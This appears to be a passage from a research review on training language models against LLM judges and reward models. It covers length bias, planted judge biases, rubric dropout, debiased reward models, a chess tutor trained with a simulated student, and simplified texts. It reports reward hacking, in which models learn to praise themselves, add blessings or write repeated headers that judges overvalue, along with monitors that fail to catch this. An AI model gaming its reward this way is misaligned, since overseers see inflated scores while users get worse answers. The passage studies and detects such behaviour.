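The 2 percent figure for web questions is uncertain because few trained answers were as short as the original ones. A run with a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model allowed a fairer comparison and gave 15 percent.

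Training with a reward for length alone worked about as well as training with a reward model, but the simulated annotators didn't simply prefer longer answers. On web questions, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the one trained with the reward model, and won nearly as often. Picking the longest of eight answers from the model before this training gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48 percent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model kept the trained model from repeating itself, so it reached the target length by being more descriptive. No people judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have found the extra description useful.

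The researchers tried to stop answers from growing longer by strengthening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, penalizing length, and leaving long answers out of training. These changes slowed the growth, but whenever training worked at all, the answers still ended up longer than at the start. Balancing the comparisons so that long answers won no more often than short ones removed the web-question reward model's correlation with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely above guessing. Before the balancing, the model had apparently learned little from those comparisons except to prefer longer answers. One other change to the data halved the correlation without reducing accuracy.

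Formatting can spread in a similar way. Bharadwaj and colleagues cite the study of lists and emojis by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues as evidence that training easily amplifies a reward model's format biases.

### Biases planted in a judge

An ordinary judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows an answer's true quality, so it is hard to tell exactly when a model starts exploiting one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. In their system, called CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against its rubric, and a second judge only checks whether the answer has a chosen feature. The reward is

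$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b_{\text{target}}$$

where $b_{\text{target}}$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. The four features were certain words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer itself. A small model, Qwen3-4B, trained with each of them on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions.

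In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the planted bias, and the biased reward kept rising while the clean reward levelled off or fell. Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the first step when the two rewards have clearly separated and the feature is common among high-scoring answers. For the first 60 steps, they also compared the odds of the feature appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

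| Task | Planted preference | Early odds ratio | Exploitation begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medicine | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medicine | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the features that correlated with success became common sooner. This may be because training for good answers also reinforces whatever those answers happen to contain, so a feature spreads before the model exploits it directly. The evidence comes from six runs, but the relation held when the researchers changed $\alpha$ to 0.3 or 1.0.

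Exploitation did not appear in two runs, the one for blessings in instruction-following and the one for the fixed format in medicine. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model rarely produced either feature by chance. In the illustration, such a feature would have almost no variance, so selection couldn't increase it however much the judge rewarded it.

Features that are easy to produce also spread faster once exploitation begins. When explicitly asked for each feature, the model produced the right words every time and self-praise 95 percent of the time, but the fixed format only 66 percent of the time. Only the format spread slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of answers, whatever the size of the bonus.

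Exploitation also lowered the model's benchmark scores. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, the model scored 31.7 before training, 33.3 after training without a planted bias, and 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On the medical benchmark, the trained model scored 47.4 without the bonus and 36.1 with it. The researchers chose the bias in each setting, and the bonus was large enough to matter, so the runs show how exploitation develops but not how often it happens with ordinary judges.

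### A widening gap between judges

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar split without planting anything. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much, graded each model's answers to questions from separate benchmarks.

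In the medical run with the largest model, the scores from the training judge and the stronger judge both rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Mahmoud and colleagues had seen the same pattern with other judges.

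The researchers rely on the change in the gap rather than its size, because a judge that is always 20 points too strict would produce a gap that doesn't widen. They acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also change as the writing changes.

Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which supports the idea that the writer had learned a form the training judge rewarded. Every science answer hit the length limit, so part of the fall in the stronger judge's score may come from answers being cut off.

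### Retraining on rewritten pairs

One remedy is to reduce the reader's bias, $b$ in the illustration. When sd($f$) is 3, halving $b$ from 0.5 to 0.25 would make selection helpful again, and the best of a hundred drafts would have a benefit of +0.65. Reducing $b$ to zero would make selection helpful however much the feature varied.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with the reward models from their rewriting study. They took human comparisons in which neither answer had a feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. Training on these pairs teaches a reward model that jargon doesn't make up for a worse answer. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the models would not see only rewritten text.

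Average miscalibration (the share of pairs in which the model disagrees with most people) fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The average combines very different results for different features. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for list structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. The reward models already favored lists about as much as people did, so training on pairs in which the list always loses made them favor lists too little. The method therefore requires knowing beforehand how much people favor each feature.

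The study measured only the corrected models' preferences. It did not show what a language model trained on those preferences would write, or whether its texts would help anyone.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout changes which criteria count toward the reward while leaving the judge unchanged. At each training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues removed a random share of a rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. They used the same remaining criteria for all answers to the same prompt, so the scores stayed comparable.

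Suppose one answer leads the others by 4 points because it satisfies a single criterion worth 4 points, "presents the steps one at a time". Another answer also leads by 4 points, but from four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average. The first answer's lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1. Random dropping therefore adds more noise to rewards that depend on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

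Near-duplicate criteria can undo the effect of randomly dropping criteria from a rubric. If a rubric separately requires that an answer be "well organised", "clearly structured" and "easy to follow", dropping each one independently half the time removes all three only 12.5 percent of the time. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved results further.

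Dropout, which leaves out some of the rubric's criteria during training, made the decline less severe. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge gave the largest model an average score of 28.2 percent in medicine with the full rubric and 30.1 percent with about half the criteria dropped. In science, the averages were 50.4 and 57.4 percent. For the two smaller models, the better of two dropout rates raised scores by 1.7 to 5.3 points. Dropping 60 percent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, and so was an alternative method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most.

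Even with dropout, the largest model's science score peaked at 69.8 percent and then fell. Without dropout, it peaked at 67.5 percent, and stopping that run at its peak would have produced a better model than training with dropout to the end. But a developer can find the peak only with a better judge than the one used in training.

Dropout also seems unlikely to remove a bias that affects every criterion. If a longer answer gets a little undeserved credit on each of twenty criteria, randomly dropping some of them disturbs its lead less than it would disturb a lead that came from only a few criteria.

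### Why a second judge may share the bias

Averaging several judges' scores for each text reduces errors that differ from one judge to another, but not a preference they share. If five judges all overvalue bullets by 0.5 per unit, their average score is off by the same amount.

Language models do seem to share many preferences, as the reward models on Planorama and the models in the highlighting study did.

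The planted biases may be an example. The model that learned to praise itself on instruction-following tasks did much worse on IFBench than the model trained without a planted bias, but scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares answers (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge rewarded some of the habits the model had picked up. The evidence is mixed, because after medical training the self-praising model scored lower on Arena-Hard than the model trained without a planted bias (8.5 against 10.6).

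A second judge can still help reveal problems, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the dropout study. When its score falls while the training judge's rises, at least one judge is wrong. But if both scores rise, the writer may have improved, or it may have learned to use a feature that both judges overvalue.

Comparing answers over time can reveal problems that are hard to see in any single answer. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads prompts, answers and total scores from a training run, without access to the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early and late answers to find a habit that has spread, then narrows down when the habit began. The better of its two versions misjudged the starting point by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. Two monitors that judged each step separately missed the problem in three of those runs. The agent only detects the problem, and the planted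 habits may be easier to notice than, say, a gradual increase in density.

### A chess tutor and a simulated student

A different approach is to reward a text for what its reader does next. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StudentSim*, trained a chess tutor this way. The tutor sees a position and a weak move that a real player made, and writes some guidance. A simulated student reads the guidance and chooses a new move. Stockfish, a chess engine, then measures how much better the new move is, and the tutor's reward is based on

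$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{improvement}}{500}\right)$$

with the improvement in hundredths of a pawn, capped at 1,500 in either direction. An improvement worth one pawn earns 0.20, and one worth five pawns earns 0.76. The guidance earns nothing for sounding helpful unless it also changes the student's move.

The student is a small language model trained on 100,000 records from 100 players on Lichess, a free chess website. Four fifths of the records pair a position with the move the player made. The rest add a tutor's guidance and a corrected move. Versions made for individual players predicted the player's actual move 51.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, given the player's history and instructions to imitate that player, did so 23.2 percent of the time. When given guidance, the individual versions found the recommended move 90.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.9 percent for GPT-5.4.

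Only the student's mistakes are learned from real behaviour. Lichess doesn't record what players do after reading a tutor's advice, so a language model wrote the guidance and the engine supplied the "corrected" move. The student therefore learned to respond to guidance as a player would if the guidance worked.

The human study compared three tutors that began from the same model. One had no further training, one was trained with GPT-5.4 as the student, and one was trained with StudentSim (the general version, not one for a particular player). Eight competitive chess players rated the tutors' guidance on 30 positions without knowing which tutor had written it, producing 74 sets of ratings.

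| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Teaching quality (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The StudentSim tutor did best on all three measures, and also when the researchers counted only the three highest-rated players. It had no misleading error in 67 of its 74 ratings, compared with 56 for the untrained tutor and 53 for the tutor trained with GPT-5.4.

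But the two trained tutors differed in more than the simulated student. The StudentSim reward was multiplied by two further numbers, one for teaching style and one for describing the board correctly:

$$e^{-2(1-p)} \times e^{-3\sum_i w_i p_i}$$

Here $p$ is the estimated probability that the guidance is Socratic, meaning that it teaches through questions. Each $p_i$ is the probability of one kind of factual error, such as naming the wrong square, and the weights $w_i$ add up to one. The reward is cut to 14 percent if the guidance is certainly not Socratic, and to 5 percent if it certainly contains every kind of error. The reward with GPT-5.4 as the student had neither factor.

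These factors directly target two of the three measures: the players' ratings of personalisation for a student who prefers Socratic teaching, and their checks of the guidance for factual errors. On teaching quality, which neither factor targets directly, the StudentSim tutor's advantage was much smaller, at 0.23 points over the GPT-5.4 version and 0.32 over the untrained one. The study therefore supports the reward as a whole but can't show how much the simulated student contributed. The researchers say that a closed model like GPT-5.4 doesn't give access to the internal states needed to calculate the two factors, but they could have calculated them with their own model and let GPT-5.4 choose only the moves.

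The style factor may also have corrected a flaw in the main reward. The easiest way to improve a student's next move is to name the best one. The individual simulators found the recommended move 99.6 percent of the time after direct correction and 76.5 percent after Socratic guidance. Without the style factor, training would probably have favoured giving away the answer, which helps the student in one position but may teach very little.

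Nobody in the study used the guidance to improve at chess, so the better ratings are evidence that people preferred it, not that they learned from it. The error counts are stronger evidence that it helps, because experts checked each sentence, and a tutor that misdescribes the board less often is probably more useful.

### Simplified texts that people understood better

Guidroz and colleagues measured comprehension directly in their trial of simplified texts. They improved the writing model's instructions over 824 rounds, using other models to grade the results, but did not train the writing model itself.

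In each round, Gemini 1.5 Flash simplified a set of short texts, and two graders scored the results. One rated readability from 1 to 10. The researchers had adjusted its prompt to match people's ratings of 129 pairs of original and simplified texts. The other grader broke the original into separate claims and checked whether the new version lost, distorted or added anything. A completely missing claim counted 2 points, for example, and an invented fact counted 4. The total score was

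$$\text{readability} - \frac{\text{error points}}{10}$$

averaged over the texts. Another Gemini model then revised the prompt. The researchers stopped when the scores levelled off, and chose the final prompt by hand from the best ones.

An invented fact lowered the score by only 0.4, equivalent to less than half a point of readability, so the score could in principle have favoured easy texts with mistakes. The trial provided an independent check. Researchers wrote two multiple-choice questions for each of 31 new texts without seeing the simplified versions, and excluded people with a background in the subject from the trial.

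People answered 44.3 percent of the questions correctly with the original texts and 48.2 percent with the simplified ones, a gain of about 4 points (plausible range 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was much larger for biomedical research papers, at 14.6 points, and was 5.5 points for finance and 3.5 for law. The overall gain remained when people had to answer without looking back at the text. People also felt more confident and found the task easier with the simplified texts.

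This is good evidence that the simplified texts helped, but weaker evidence for grading by models, because nobody tested the starting prompt. A plain instruction to simplify the text might have helped people just as much as the prompt found after 824 rounds of search. Tuning a prompt also changes a writer less than training its weights does, so the writer had less room to exploit the graders' weaknesses here than in the rubric experiments.

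### What the successful cases share

These methods may have done better because the reader was fitted to people, because the reward depended on an outcome outside the text, or because the researchers tested the result on people. The table compares the two cases with the early reward model for web questions and with the circuit lessons by Ai and colleagues, in which LLM judges helped choose explanations.

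| Case | Reader fitted to people | Outcome outside the text | Test on people | Result for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues, web questions | Yes, to their preferences | No | None | Unknown |
| Ai and colleagues, circuit lessons | No | No | Solving problems | No detectable gain over self-teaching |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues, chess tutor | Partly, to their moves | Yes, the next move | Expert ratings | Fewer errors, better ratings |
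| Guidroz and colleagues, simplified texts | Partly, to their readability ratings | No | Comprehension | 3.9 points more correct answers |

Fitting the model reader to human behaviour isn't enough by itself. The reward model for web questions had learned from human choices, and the answers still more than doubled in length. It may matter which human behaviour the reader imitates. A chess player's mistakes show what the player doesn't know, while a person's choice between two answers also reflects how impressive the answers look.

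An outcome outside the text makes it harder for a writer to gain from form alone, but it can't be necessary for training to help people, because only the chess tutor had one. Guidroz and colleagues used a weaker substitute, checking each claim against the original text. This protected the content while the readability grader pushed for simpler wording, just as a strong term for $q$ limits the damage from $f$.

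A final test on people can't improve a finished text, but it can show whether the method that produced it worked. Such tests revealed both successes, and they showed that the method used for the circuit lessons failed. People can also contribute earlier. Before their main trial, Guidroz and colleagues ran three smaller ones and used the results to guide the model's development.

None of these four readers learned from how well people performed after reading a text. The chess simulator came closest, but its examples of students following advice were artificial. Collecting real examples would require a tutor to advise many players and record their next moves, including the moves of players who misunderstood the advice.
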